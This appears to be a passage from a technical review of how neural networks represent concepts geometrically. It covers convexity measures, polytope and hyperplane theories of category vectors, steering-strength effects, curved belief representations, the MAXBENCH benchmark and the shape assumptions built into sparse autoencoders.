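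Euclidean convexity follows the definition of a convex set. To measure it for a given class and layer, the researchers took pairs of activations from that class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the segment between each pair, and fed each point through the rest of the network. The score is the share of these points that the network assigns to the same class. If the network classifies 8 of the 10 points between two cat activations as cats, the pair scores 80%.

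Graph convexity was measured on a graph linking each activation to its ten nearest neighbours. For two examples of the same class, the score is the share of intermediate points on the shortest path between them that belong to that class. Directly linked pairs score 100%, and pairs with no path between them score zero.

The two scores can differ. A crescent-shaped class can have perfect graph convexity because the path follows its curve, even though a straight line between its tips leaves the crescent. Conversely, a class made up of two separate clusters inside one convex region has perfect Euclidean convexity, but the path between the clusters may run through examples of another class. Across classes, the two scores had a correlation of 0.57. Only Euclidean convexity tests for convex sets in the ordinary sense.

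### Scores for five kinds of data

Tětková and colleagues tested one network for each of five kinds of data. The table gives accuracy with the network frozen and after fine-tuning, which trains the network itself further on the labelled classes. The last column gives the graph convexity of the pretrained network when the labels are random.

| Data | Network | Classes | Accuracy, frozen → fine-tuned | Random-label score |
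|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | data2vec | 1,000 | 47% → 84% | 0.13% |
| Wrist movements | 1D ResNet | 4 | 72% → 77% | 25% |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 64% → 99.9% | 9% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | 60% → 69% | 5% |
| Blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | 85% → 94% | 13% |

Convexity generally rose from early to late layers, and fine-tuning raised it further. For wrist movements, Euclidean convexity in the pretrained network rose from about 80% at the first measured layer to 100% at the last. For blood cells, fine-tuning raised graph convexity at the last layer from 78.4% to 98.9%. For newsgroup posts, the pretrained network's graph convexity barely changed across layers, but its Euclidean convexity rose sharply in the second half of the network.

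All the scores were well above the random-label baseline, which is close to one divided by the number of classes. But any labelling that puts neighbours together will beat this baseline, whether or not it matches a human concept, because random labels scatter each class among all the others. In the supplement to the published version, Tětková and colleagues grouped image activations with 24 versions of standard clustering methods and measured the clusters' graph convexity. After adjustment for the number of clusters, graph convexity had a correlation of 0.86 with the silhouette coefficient, which measures how compact and well separated clusters are. Graph convexity therefore seems to largely measure how well a class clusters.

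Classes with higher convexity in the pretrained network also tended to have higher accuracy after fine-tuning. The preprint reports correlations of 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, so each score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. In the supplement's breakdown for graph convexity, a straight line explains 7% of the variation for photographs, 69% for wrist movements, 12% for newsgroup posts, 1% for spoken digits and 18% for blood cells. The 69% comes from only four classes, so a fit that close can easily arise by chance. The relation for photographs is weak, but with 1,000 classes it is unlikely to be chance. It may also have a simple cause, since a class that looks unlike all the others should both cluster well and be easy to learn.

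*Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), an article from the researchers' university, quotes study leader Lars Kai Hansen as saying that convexity "might be a fundamental property that emerges naturally as machines learn". Jensen compares a convex region to a rubber band stretched around a group of similar ideas. The band encloses a bounded region, but it can be stretched around any set of examples. The scores measure whether the network treats the space inside the band as part of the class and give no information about the space outside it.

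### Why the last layer always scores 100%

Euclidean convexity has to reach 100% at the last layer, whatever the classes are. The classifier computes a weighted sum for each class k, a_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k, and the softmax function gives the class with the largest sum the highest probability. The network therefore chooses class k over class j where

(w_k − w_j)·x > b_j − b_k.

This is a half-space without its boundary. The region for class k is the intersection of these half-spaces, one for each other class, so it is convex, like the cell around a prototype. A classifier trained to separate toasters and penguins from submarines and cacti would also have perfectly convex regions at its last layer.

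Most of these regions are also unbounded. As with prototypes, a bounded region in d dimensions requires at least d + 2 classes. The last layers in the study have 768 or more dimensions, so a bounded region would require at least 770 classes. The networks for movements, digits, newsgroup posts and blood cells have between 4 and 20 classes. Their last-layer regions are all convex, and with so few classes, they are all unbounded.

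The photograph network has 1,000 classes in 768 dimensions, so some of its regions could be bounded, depending on the weight vectors. If w_k lies outside the convex hull of the other weight vectors, there is a direction v in which w_k·v is larger than w_j·v for every other class j. Moving in that direction increases class k's lead over every other class without limit, so its region is unbounded. In high dimensions, most points in a random set lie outside the hull of the rest. Even a vector at the centre of the set would need 1,536 others, pointing in random directions, to have an even chance of being inside their hull, and this network has only 999 others.

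Scores at earlier layers are more informative because activations there still pass through nonlinear layers. But if those later layers together acted as an affine map, every segment at the earlier layer would become a segment at the last layer, and each class would score 100% at the earlier layer too. A high score could therefore mean that the later layers bend straight lines only slightly, rather than that the class is a natural concept. One could check this by training the last-layer classifier on meaningless classes and measuring their Euclidean convexity at earlier layers. The reported random-label baselines cover only graph convexity.

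Training on labels also gives a reason to expect the rise after fine-tuning. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes neural collapse, a result by Papyan and colleagues in which the examples of each class gather at one corner of a simplex at the last layer of a classification network. A simplex is the generalisation of a triangle and a tetrahedron to any number of dimensions. Other researchers have extended the result to language models by treating next-word prediction as a kind of classification.

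With three classes in the plane, neural collapse would put the examples in tight clusters at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the weight vectors point toward these clusters and the biases are equal, the classifier assigns each class a 120° wedge. The examples of the first class might fit in a disc of radius 0.01, but the classifier still assigns (30, 0) to that class. Both convexity scores would be perfect, but neither would measure how far the class region extends beyond its examples.

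### What the scores cannot tell apart

Affine maps preserve convexity. Tětková and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a good measure should not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. They also prove that graph convexity stays the same under rotations, shifts and uniform scaling. If every activation doubles, all distances double, so nearest neighbours and shortest paths stay the same. Stretching coordinates by different amounts can change the graph. For example, if the only points are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.5), the nearest neighbour of (0, 0) is (1, 0). Doubling the first coordinate moves (1, 0) to (2, 0), which makes (0, 1.5) the nearest.

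Because the scores are stable in this way, we cannot use them to settle the argument from scaling. If a network doubled every activation from one layer to the next, most bounded regions would cover different points, while every linear subspace would stay the same. The doubling would not change the graph score, and it would not change the Euclidean score either if later layers adjusted to the new scale.

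The Euclidean score tests only points that lie between two examples. A ball, a half-space, a convex cone and a subspace all contain the segments between their points, so they all score 100%. More examples would make the estimate more precise but would not distinguish these shapes. Graph convexity also does not indicate how flat a class is. Across the 1,000 photograph classes, its correlations with three estimates of a class's dimensionality were between −0.07 and 0.09.

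A low Euclidean score would be evidence against both a single convex region and a subspace, and would fit a curved shape or several separate pieces. High scores at middle layers are therefore evidence for interpolation, meaning that the network usually classifies a mixture of two cat representations as a cat. Both main views predict such interpolation.

### Convexity and human judgements

If convexity comes from the way people judge similarity, as Gärdenfors's theory suggests, networks with more convex classes might also agree better with people. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) compared convexity in vision transformers with the models' alignment to human behavioural data, and found a correlation in both pretrained and fine-tuned models.

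They also found that training a model to agree with human judgements generally made its classes more convex, but increasing convexity through fine-tuning had inconsistent effects on agreement. This suggests that convexity is partly a by-product of grouping similar things together. If it were what makes a network's categories humanlike, we would expect increasing it to improve agreement more reliably. Fine-tuning can group things by labels that ignore many of the similarities people notice, such as that between a wolf and a husky.

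The link to human judgement also doesn't show whether concept regions are bounded. People can judge that a husky is more like a wolf than like a teapot even if none of the three categories has an outer limit.

### Categories as corners

In earlier work, Park and colleagues represented a concept such as male⇒female by a direction in the final read-out of a language model. A direction has no particular length. In their 2025 paper, they show how to give a length to the vector for an attribute such as "is an animal", so that the vectors for several attributes can serve as the corners of a polytope.

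They begin with a strict requirement. Adding any positive multiple of the animal vector ℓ to the final activation must make an animal word more likely, without changing the relative probability of a mammal and a bird. Let g(y) be the vector for token y, shifted and rescaled so that the token vectors have equal spread in all directions. Adding ℓ to an activation changes the log-odds between "dog" and "cat" by

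ℓ·(g("dog") − g("cat")).

If "dog" had a larger dot product with ℓ than "cat", moving towards "animal" would also favour dogs over cats, which would violate the requirement. The two words must therefore have the same dot product with ℓ, and so must every other animal word. Non-animal words must also all have the same dot product with ℓ, and a suitable choice of origin makes it zero. Animal words then all lie on one hyperplane, and the animal vector is the perpendicular from the origin to that hyperplane.

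A category variable such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} has one such vector for each value, and Park and colleagues define its representation as the convex hull of those vectors. For four values this is a tetrahedron, unless the vectors lie in one plane. The tetrahedron is bounded because they chose a convex hull, which is bounded for any finite set of points. They did not test whether a point inside it represents a mixture of mammal and bird, or whether "mammal" stops applying beyond its corner.

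The requirement rules out an end because it must hold for every positive multiple of the vector. In one experiment on Gemma-2B, adding the normalised vector for plant⇒animal raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average. It changed the log-odds of reptiles against mammals by only −0.06 on average, although individual word pairs varied by about 1.2. Since the final read-out is linear, these changes are the same in every context, and adding ten times the vector would raise the log-odds of animals against plants by 51.3 on average. In the same theory, the polytope for a category variable is therefore bounded, but the hyperplane for each value and the effect of moving towards it are unbounded.

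The theory also predicts that a parent concept's vector is perpendicular to the step from parent to child, for example from "animal" to "mammal". A model could then make mammals more likely relative to other animals without making animals as a whole more or less likely.

Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For the nouns, they fitted each vector on 70% of a category's words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where 1 means a word lies on the category's hyperplane and 0 means it is unrelated, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the average for held-out words also fell to around 0. This is good evidence that words in the same category have similar projections onto the category's vector. It supports the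 theory's affine hyperplanes more directly than its polytopes.

### Random categories form the same shapes

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and its longer successor, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, applied the same method to five meaningless categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated words. One began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus", and another with "sandwich", "yo-yo" and "plank". These categories also formed a simplex. The real animal categories still formed one when random, untrained vectors replaced the model's token vectors.

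This follows from the number of dimensions. Two points always lie on a line, and three points form a triangle unless they happen to line up. In general, k points form a simplex with k − 1 dimensions unless they all lie in a flat space with fewer dimensions. Five points need only four dimensions, and Gemma-2B has 2,048. A simplex becomes impossible only with 2,050 points or more, so even all 957 WordNet categories together could form one.

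Hyperplanes are easy to find if they are tested only on the words used to find them. A vector that has the same dot product with 100 token vectors must satisfy 100 equations, and it has 2,048 entries to adjust. If the 100 token vectors are linearly independent, an exact solution always exists, whether the words are all mammals or are unrelated. The same vector could also have a dot product of zero with more than 1,900 other token vectors.

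*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes a similar argument about the right angles between parent and child vectors. Suppose that six token vectors, a to f, have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. We can invent a category "blegg" that contains a, b and c, and a subcategory "lant" that contains only a. The vector for blegg is (a + b + c)/3, which has a dot product of 1/3 with each blegg and zero with the other tokens. The vector for lant is a itself. The dot product of the blegg vector with the step from blegg to lant is

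(a + b + c)/3 · (a − (a + b + c)/3) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The predicted right angle appears even though the categories are invented. If a model had as many dimensions as tokens, rescaling the token vectors to equal spread would make them exactly perpendicular. Gemma has 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be perpendicular. But the cosine of the angle between two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions is typically about 0.02 from zero, so the calculation still roughly holds.

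### Park's answer

In a reply, Park accepted that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described the ones the revised paper adds. The first baseline replaces each category's parent with a random category. The cosine is then far from zero, so high dimensionality alone does not explain the right angles.

The second baseline shuffles the token vectors, which turns each category into a random list of words but keeps every child's list inside its parent's. The right angles remained, as the blegg example predicts. Park and colleagues then estimated each vector from a separate random 70% of its category's words, so that a child's training words were no longer all among its parent's. The cosine moved to about −0.2 with the shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones. This is reasonable evidence that the right angles partly reflect meaning.

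Park also disputed the critics' example of joy and sadness, in which the two concepts appeared to be perpendicular. The critics had plotted the joy words without estimating a vector for joy. When Park estimated one from the critics' word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22. The critics had expected opposites to have a negative cosine, but in Park's theory joy and sadness share a component for emotion, which raises the cosine.

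The reply does not dispute that random categories also form simplices. Park describes the contribution as giving vectors a length, which "naturally leads to polytope representations", and adds that words should cluster at the corners but are slightly dispersed in practice. The plot of the animal polytope can't show that real categories are different, because it includes words that were used to fix the corners. The test on held-out words is more convincing. A new mammal lands near the mammal hyperplane, but a random list containing "toaster" and "penguin" gives no basis for predicting where its next word will land. Real categories therefore differ from random ones in that their members, including new ones, lie near the same hyperplane, not in that their vectors form a polytope.

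### How to test for an edge

Researchers could make the Euclidean score sensitive to boundedness with a small change, by extending the line past the two examples and running those points through the network in the same way. A few well-chosen points outside the examples can distinguish shapes that have the same convexity score.

Suppose the examples of red lie near (3, 0). The table shows which of three distant points would still count as red under each of five possible shapes for the concept. The wedge extends 19.5° on either side of the horizontal axis.

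| Shape of red | Convexity score | (30, 0) | (−3, 0) | (3, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc of radius 1 around (3, 0) | 100% | No | No | No |
| Wedge around the horizontal axis | 100% | Yes | No | No |
| Half-plane with first coordinate at least 2 | 100% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Horizontal axis (linear subspace) | 100% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vertical line through (3, 0) (affine subspace) | 100% | No | No | Yes |

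In a real network, such a test has to start at a layer followed by other nonlinear layers. It would reveal nothing new at the final read-out of a language model, which has no biases, because algebra already shows that the region where any given token is the most probable is a cone. In a transformer, the test also has to enlarge only the red part of an activation, because normalisation largely cancels the effect of enlarging the whole activation.

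The choice of response also matters, because a classifier that must choose between red, blue and green will pick one at every point, even where none of them makes sense. It is better to use a test that can fail, such as whether the model still describes the object as red when its output is unrestricted.

Finally, a network may stop working altogether on activations unlike any that occurred in training. Gibberish at (30, 0) wouldn't show that red has an edge between 3 and 30. Researchers would need to take steps of the same length in unrelated directions for comparison, and check that the model still outputs the object's correct shape and size at the point where it stops outputting "red".

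## Steering and recovery tests of the rival shapes

Steering lets researchers create activations that no ordinary input produces, so they can use it to test whether a concept extends beyond the data. The usual method replaces an activation h with h + αv while the model runs, where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength.

The rival shapes imply different results as α grows. If red is a half-space or a cone around v, the output should become redder and redder. If red is a bounded region, the effect should grow, then stall or turn into something else, as Fel and colleagues infer from the Minkowski hypothesis. If the values of a variable lie on a curve, a straight push should leave the curve and change things the experimenter did not mean to change. Under the affine subspaces of Rajendran and colleagues, a push along the redness direction should lead from one value to the next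 without end.

In a transformer, however, the effect of steering must level off whatever the concept's shape. Later modules add only vectors of limited length, so as the steering strength α grows, the added vector αv dominates the normalised vector that reaches the read-out. The next-token probabilities then approach values that depend on v but not on the prompt.

Fluency must fail in the same limit, because a model that gives the next word the same probabilities regardless of the preceding text cannot write a sentence. So neither a stall nor gibberish is evidence of an edge. Output that stays fluent and on topic while the concept fades would be better evidence.

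### Dose and effect

Steering usually succeeds most often at a moderate strength. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) sorts steered outputs into understeered, successful and oversteered. For every model and method tested, as the steering strength α increased, the understeered share fell steadily, the oversteered share rose steadily, and the success rate rose and then fell. This looks like what we would expect if concepts were bounded regions.

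Scoring the concept separately from the quality of the text suggests a different explanation. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), a language model rated how strongly each output expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. As steering strength increased, the concept rating rose and the other two fell. Steering with the negated vector made the output express the opposite concept, also more strongly as strength increased. This is how a ray or a half-space would behave, whereas a linear subspace for the concept value would have to contain the negated vector too.

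*Steerable by Design* (2026) reports results for two models. It steered Pythia-2.8B-SFT with a difference-in-means vector, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. The other model, Mancelle-3B, learned during pretraining to respond to a steering signal. The last column is the harmonic mean of fluency and instruction-following, which is close to zero if either score is.

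| Model and method | Strength | Concept score | Fluency and instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B-SFT, added vector | 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| Pythia-2.8B-SFT, added vector | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-2.8B-SFT, added vector | 4 | Still rising | 0.04 |
| Mancelle-3B, conditioning | 3 | 0.37 | 1.30 |
| Mancelle-3B, conditioning | 6 | 1.31 | 1.19 |

Pythia's text became incoherent long before the concept faded. The rising concept score is weak evidence that the concept is unbounded, because the judge was finding concept-related words in incoherent text. Mancelle expressed its concepts more strongly than Pythia did at strength 0.4 and lost little fluency. The models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but a model can evidently express a concept strongly without ruining the text.

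Aparin and Gaintseva's strongest setting is a partial exception because the gain in the targeted behaviour shrank there, but steering had already broken the models. Steering strengths also have no common unit. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, a probe-based method needed strengths more than 20 times smaller on LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct than on the other two models. A peak at α = 2 therefore doesn't show how far away a boundary is, even within one method.

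### Breakdown without an edge

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that a concept with no edge can still show a peak for most of its words. The proof is for a simplified model with a linear read-out and no normalisation. The model learns a separate vector for each context and exactly reproduces the next-token probabilities of its training data. A concept is a set of tokens, such as the words for animals, and the steering vector v is a difference in means.

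Steering multiplies the probability of each token z by e^(αM(z)), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. M(z) is the average logarithm of z's probability in contexts with the concept, minus the same average in contexts without it. It follows that

d/dα log p(z) = M(z) − M̄(α),

where M̄(α) is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering shifts probability towards tokens with high M, so M̄ keeps rising. A token gains probability only until M̄ overtakes its own M. The tokens with the highest M never reach that point, and in the end they take all the probability.

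Suppose a context allows three tokens: "table" with M = 0, "cat" with M = 1 and "dog" with M = 2.

| α | "table" | "cat" | "dog" | Both animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 57.4% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% | 99.6% |

The probability that the model names an animal rises throughout, but the probability of "cat" rises and then falls. An experimenter who tracked only "cat" might conclude that steering had gone past the edge of the concept. At α = 5 the model outputs "dog" almost every time, which a judge would mark down as repetitive.

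Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, as steering strength increases, tokens outside the target concept peak before those inside it. A range of strengths can therefore favour the concept before the output collapses onto a few words. The position of each peak depends on the context, so one strength won't suit every prompt. They report that experiments on eleven language models support the theory, which is based on artificial data where each context contains tokens from only one concept.

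Real activations also carry grammar, topic and position, and a large αv shrinks all of these in the normalised copy. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite Stickland and colleagues' finding that strong steering can reduce a model's performance about as much as halving its training compute. The polytope experiment on InceptionV1 is similarly ambiguous because it moved whole activations outside their usual range.

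### A belief stored along a curve

The prediction for curved sets concerns points between ordinary activations, so an experimenter can test it without extreme steering strengths. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues tested it in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), using a variable whose true value they knew. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model has a single token for each of these numbers, so its next-token probabilities form a histogram over them. After about 100 numbers, the histogram closely matched the distribution the numbers were drawn from.

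Sarfati and colleagues then recorded activations for means from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and for standard deviations from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. In a late layer, each series lay along a smooth, clearly curved path. Other models in the Llama, LFM and OLMo families showed similar curves.

Linear probes nevertheless identified the correct one of nine means 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last, compared with 11% by chance. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 did worse on pairs of means farther along the curve. The mean is linearly readable at every point, in a direction that rotates as the mean changes.

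The steering test started with last-layer activations for μ = 300 and added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. On the linear view, this should produce a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, but the distribution was much too wide by the time its mean reached 500. Moving the activations along a smooth curve through the average activations for intermediate values of μ kept the standard deviation close to 100.

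The failure of the straight path is a fact about this network, since nothing about normal distributions requires it. The logarithm of a normal density is −(t − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and for every number t,

½[(t − 300)² + (t − 700)²] = (t − 500)² + 200².

Averaging the log-probabilities for means of 300 and 700 therefore gives exactly the normal distribution with mean 500 and the same σ. Averaging the probabilities would give a two-humped distribution with a standard deviation of about 224. The straight path would work if the read-out were purely linear and the model matched each distribution perfectly. In the real model, the match is only approximate, and normalisation puts the vectors that reach the read-out on an ellipsoid, which contains no straight segments.

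An activation can also leave the curve and stay within the ordinary range. In another experiment, the numbers switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through the list. The mean of the model's distribution adjusted quickly, but the distribution widened and took about 300 more numbers to narrow again. The model therefore produces wide distributions without steering when the evidence changes, and some linearly steered activations may resemble those states.

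Steering with probe directions had the same problem. Adding the difference between the probe vectors for 700 and 300 changed the spread as well as the mean. Steering along a path that followed the probe vectors as they gradually turned kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

One further result counts against separate subspaces for separate variables. If the mean and the standard deviation each contributed their own vector, the activation for any combination would be

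c(μ, σ) = c₀ + u(μ) + v(σ),

with u and v taken from the two measured curves. Activations predicted in this way did not match the real ones. The mean and the spread interact, at least in this model, so no fixed displacement changes one and leaves the other alone. Sarfati and colleagues caution that their results cover only numerical sequences.

### Sampling from a recovered shape

Appapogu and colleagues test candidate shapes by sampling points from each one and checking what the model writes. Their benchmark, MAXBENCH, covers six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years), ten methods and four models. A good representation of animals should be exclusive, meaning that every sampled point leads to text about animals, and complete, meaning that the samples cover birds and fish as well as mammals.

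For an affine subspace with directions L and offset b, they draw coordinates z from a bell curve and form the point s = Lz + b. They then replace the activation h with

(1 − α)h + αs,

and let the model answer an unrelated request. Another language model rates concept, fluency and instruction-following from 0 to 2. A diversity score, also from 0 to 2, measures how evenly the outputs cover the concept's members and categories. The MAXBENCH score is the harmonic mean of all four. The formula moves h towards s and never past it, and the tuning keeps s within the usual range of activations. The benchmark therefore tests which points near the data belong to a concept, and leaves open how far the concept extends.

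The table gives the average MAXBENCH score for some of the methods and baselines.

| Representation | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction (difference in means) | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Several sparse-autoencoder directions | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| One piece of a mixture of factor analysers | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Affine subspace (pairwise differences) | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
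| Ball around the concept's average | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

Affine subspaces beat single directions in all four models, although for Llama the gap is small compared with the variation between concepts. The gain comes mostly from exclusivity. In Gemma-3-1B, the concept score rises from 0.63 for the single direction to 1.64 for the affine subspace, while diversity rises only from 1.42 to 1.53. In Qwen, the concept score rises from 0.40 to 0.99 and diversity from 1.36 to 1.52.

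The offset b accounts for much of this advantage. When Appapogu and colleagues set b to zero, which turns each affine subspace into a linear one, scores fell in every model. The number of directions mattered less, as scores were roughly stable between 1 and 16 directions. In Gemma-3-1B, a ball around the average scored nearly as well as the affine methods, which they see as possible indirect support for concepts as prototypes. The ball did badly in the other three models, so the directions matter there as well as the offset.

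These results are evidence against the idea that a concept such as "animal" fills a linear subspace through the origin. Half of the samples drawn symmetrically around the origin fall on the wrong side of a single direction, which may explain the low concept scores. A ray would avoid this problem, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

The comparison is also confounded because the offset, the concept's average activation, includes whatever all activations have in common. Without the offset, the formula pulls h towards the origin and weakens that shared part. Using the average of unrelated activations as the offset would show how much of the gain comes from the concept's own location. The current results fit either an affine subspace that does not pass through the origin or a bounded region around a centre.

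Sampling from the affine subspaces also produced many examples that were not used to fit them. In Gemma-3-1B, the pairwise-difference method produced an average of 72 instances of animals outside its training list, compared with 6 for a single direction learned by ReFT-r1. A recovered shape can therefore cover more of a concept than the examples used to fit it, as expected whether concepts are convex regions or subspaces.

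For days of the week, Appapogu and colleagues added a curve fitted through the average activation for each day.

| Representation of days | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Affine subspace (pairwise differences) | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Curve fitted to all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve fitted with some days withheld | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |

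The affine methods also had some days withheld, so the last row is the fair comparison. The curve does better in one model and worse in two. The two losses make sense, even if days lie on a circle, if the model reads the day from the angle, as Engels and colleagues' experiment suggested. Most points of the plane are off the circle, but nearly all of them would then correspond to some day.

Prompting beat every other method in the three larger models. In Llama, prompting scored 1.98 for concept and 1.96 for fluency, so these models can express the concepts fully in good prose. The lower steering scores reflect the interventions and are poor evidence of limits in the concepts.

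### Autoencoders that fix the shape in advance

Every method in MAXBENCH returns the kind of shape it assumes, and so do sparse autoencoders. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives a sparse autoencoder's assumptions from its encoder, which computes the coefficients. It defines a unit's receptive field as the set of activations for which the unit's coefficient is positive. A unit can match a concept cleanly only if its receptive field can take the concept's shape.

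In a standard autoencoder, a unit computes w·x + b and replaces negative results with zero, so its receptive field is a half-space. The same is true of the JumpReLU variant, which adds a threshold. A TopK autoencoder computes a weighted sum for every unit and keeps the k largest. Without biases, multiplying x by a positive number doesn't change the ranking, so each receptive field consists of cones, which Hindupur and colleagues call hyperpyramids. Such an autoencoder can separate concepts by angle but not by length.

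Hindupur and colleagues designed another autoencoder, SpaDE, for concepts that differ in distance. It measures the squared distance from x to each of a set of prototypes and converts the distances into nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Only prototypes that are close to x relative to the others get a positive weight.

The constraint on the weights also determines where reconstructions can lie. In a standard or TopK autoencoder, the coefficients are non-negative and have no fixed total, so the reconstructions lie in cones, as Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* In SpaDE, as within a tile of the Minkowski hypothesis, the weights sum to 1, so every reconstruction lies in the bounded convex hull of the dictionary vectors. (A constant term in the decoder shifts the cone or the hull without changing its shape.)

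If concepts have prototypes at 0, 4 and 10 on a line, and SpaDE uses these prototypes as its dictionary, then at x = 1,000 all the weight goes to the prototype at 10 and the reconstruction is 10. A standard autoencoder with one direction along the line can reconstruct 1,000 exactly. The same concept would therefore look bounded with SpaDE and unbounded with the standard autoencoder, and neither result depends on how the network treats an activation of 1,000. SpaDE's receptive fields can still be unbounded, as can the regions closest to each prototype in a nearest-prototype model.

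Hindupur and colleagues first compared the autoencoders on artificial clusters in the plane, some close to the origin and others farther away. No half-space could isolate certain clusters near the origin. Similarly, on a line with clusters at −2, 2 and 6, any half-line that contains the middle cluster also contains one of the others. Standard and JumpReLU units had an F1 score of 1, meaning perfect detection, on a cluster that a half-space could isolate, but no more than 0.5 on one that no half-space could. SpaDE scored 1 on both.

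A second experiment used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The TopK autoencoder explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other autoencoders could use more units for larger clusters.

SpaDE also did well on real activations. In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, its best units identified parts of speech perfectly. In DINOv2, it had the best units for all ten image classes tested, with perfect scores for four, including French horns and gas pumps. This is evidence that the examples of these concepts form compact clusters. The tests contained no activations far outside the clusters, so they provide no evidence that the concepts have an edge. Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that SpaDE is the best choice in general.

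Bhalla and colleagues ask what happens when a standard kind of autoencoder meets a curved set. They model activations as sums of points on manifolds, as *Structuring Sparsity* does, and distinguish three outcomes:

- In capture, a small, fixed group of units spans the subspace that contains the whole curve.
- In shattering, different units cover different stretches of the curve and are rarely active together.
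- In dilution, many units overlap, and no small group accounts for the curve.

Capture is harder when coefficients must be non-negative. Two vectors can then cover only a wedge of a plane, so a circle around the origin needs at least three vectors even though it lies in two dimensions. On artificial data with 48 known shapes, capture was best when about four units were active at a time. Fewer active units led to shattering, and more led to dilution.

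Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and examined concepts such as years, colours, temperatures and days. The autoencoders showed dilution, needing far more units for each curve than the curve had dimensions. Some of the units for years tracked the decade, and others responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years. A researcher who examined one of these units alone would see an isolated direction and might miss the curve. This fragmentation may also explain why steering with single units often works poorly, since each unit's direction follows the curve only over a short stretch.

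To find the groups afterwards, they fitted a model of which units are active together. If s_i is 1 when unit i is active and −1 otherwise, the model sets

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i),

with the first sum over all pairs of units. The number h_i accounts for how often a unit is active overall, and J_ij for the direct link between two units. Units that span a curve together have positive links, while units that divide it between them have negative ones. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues regard it as a workaround, because units that respond to several concepts blur the links.

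They also coloured points in the space around the days of the week by which autoencoder unit responded most strongly. The TopK autoencoder divided the space by angle, while the standard one divided it with straight cuts. Both used activations from the same layer of the same model, so the difference in shape came from the autoencoders.
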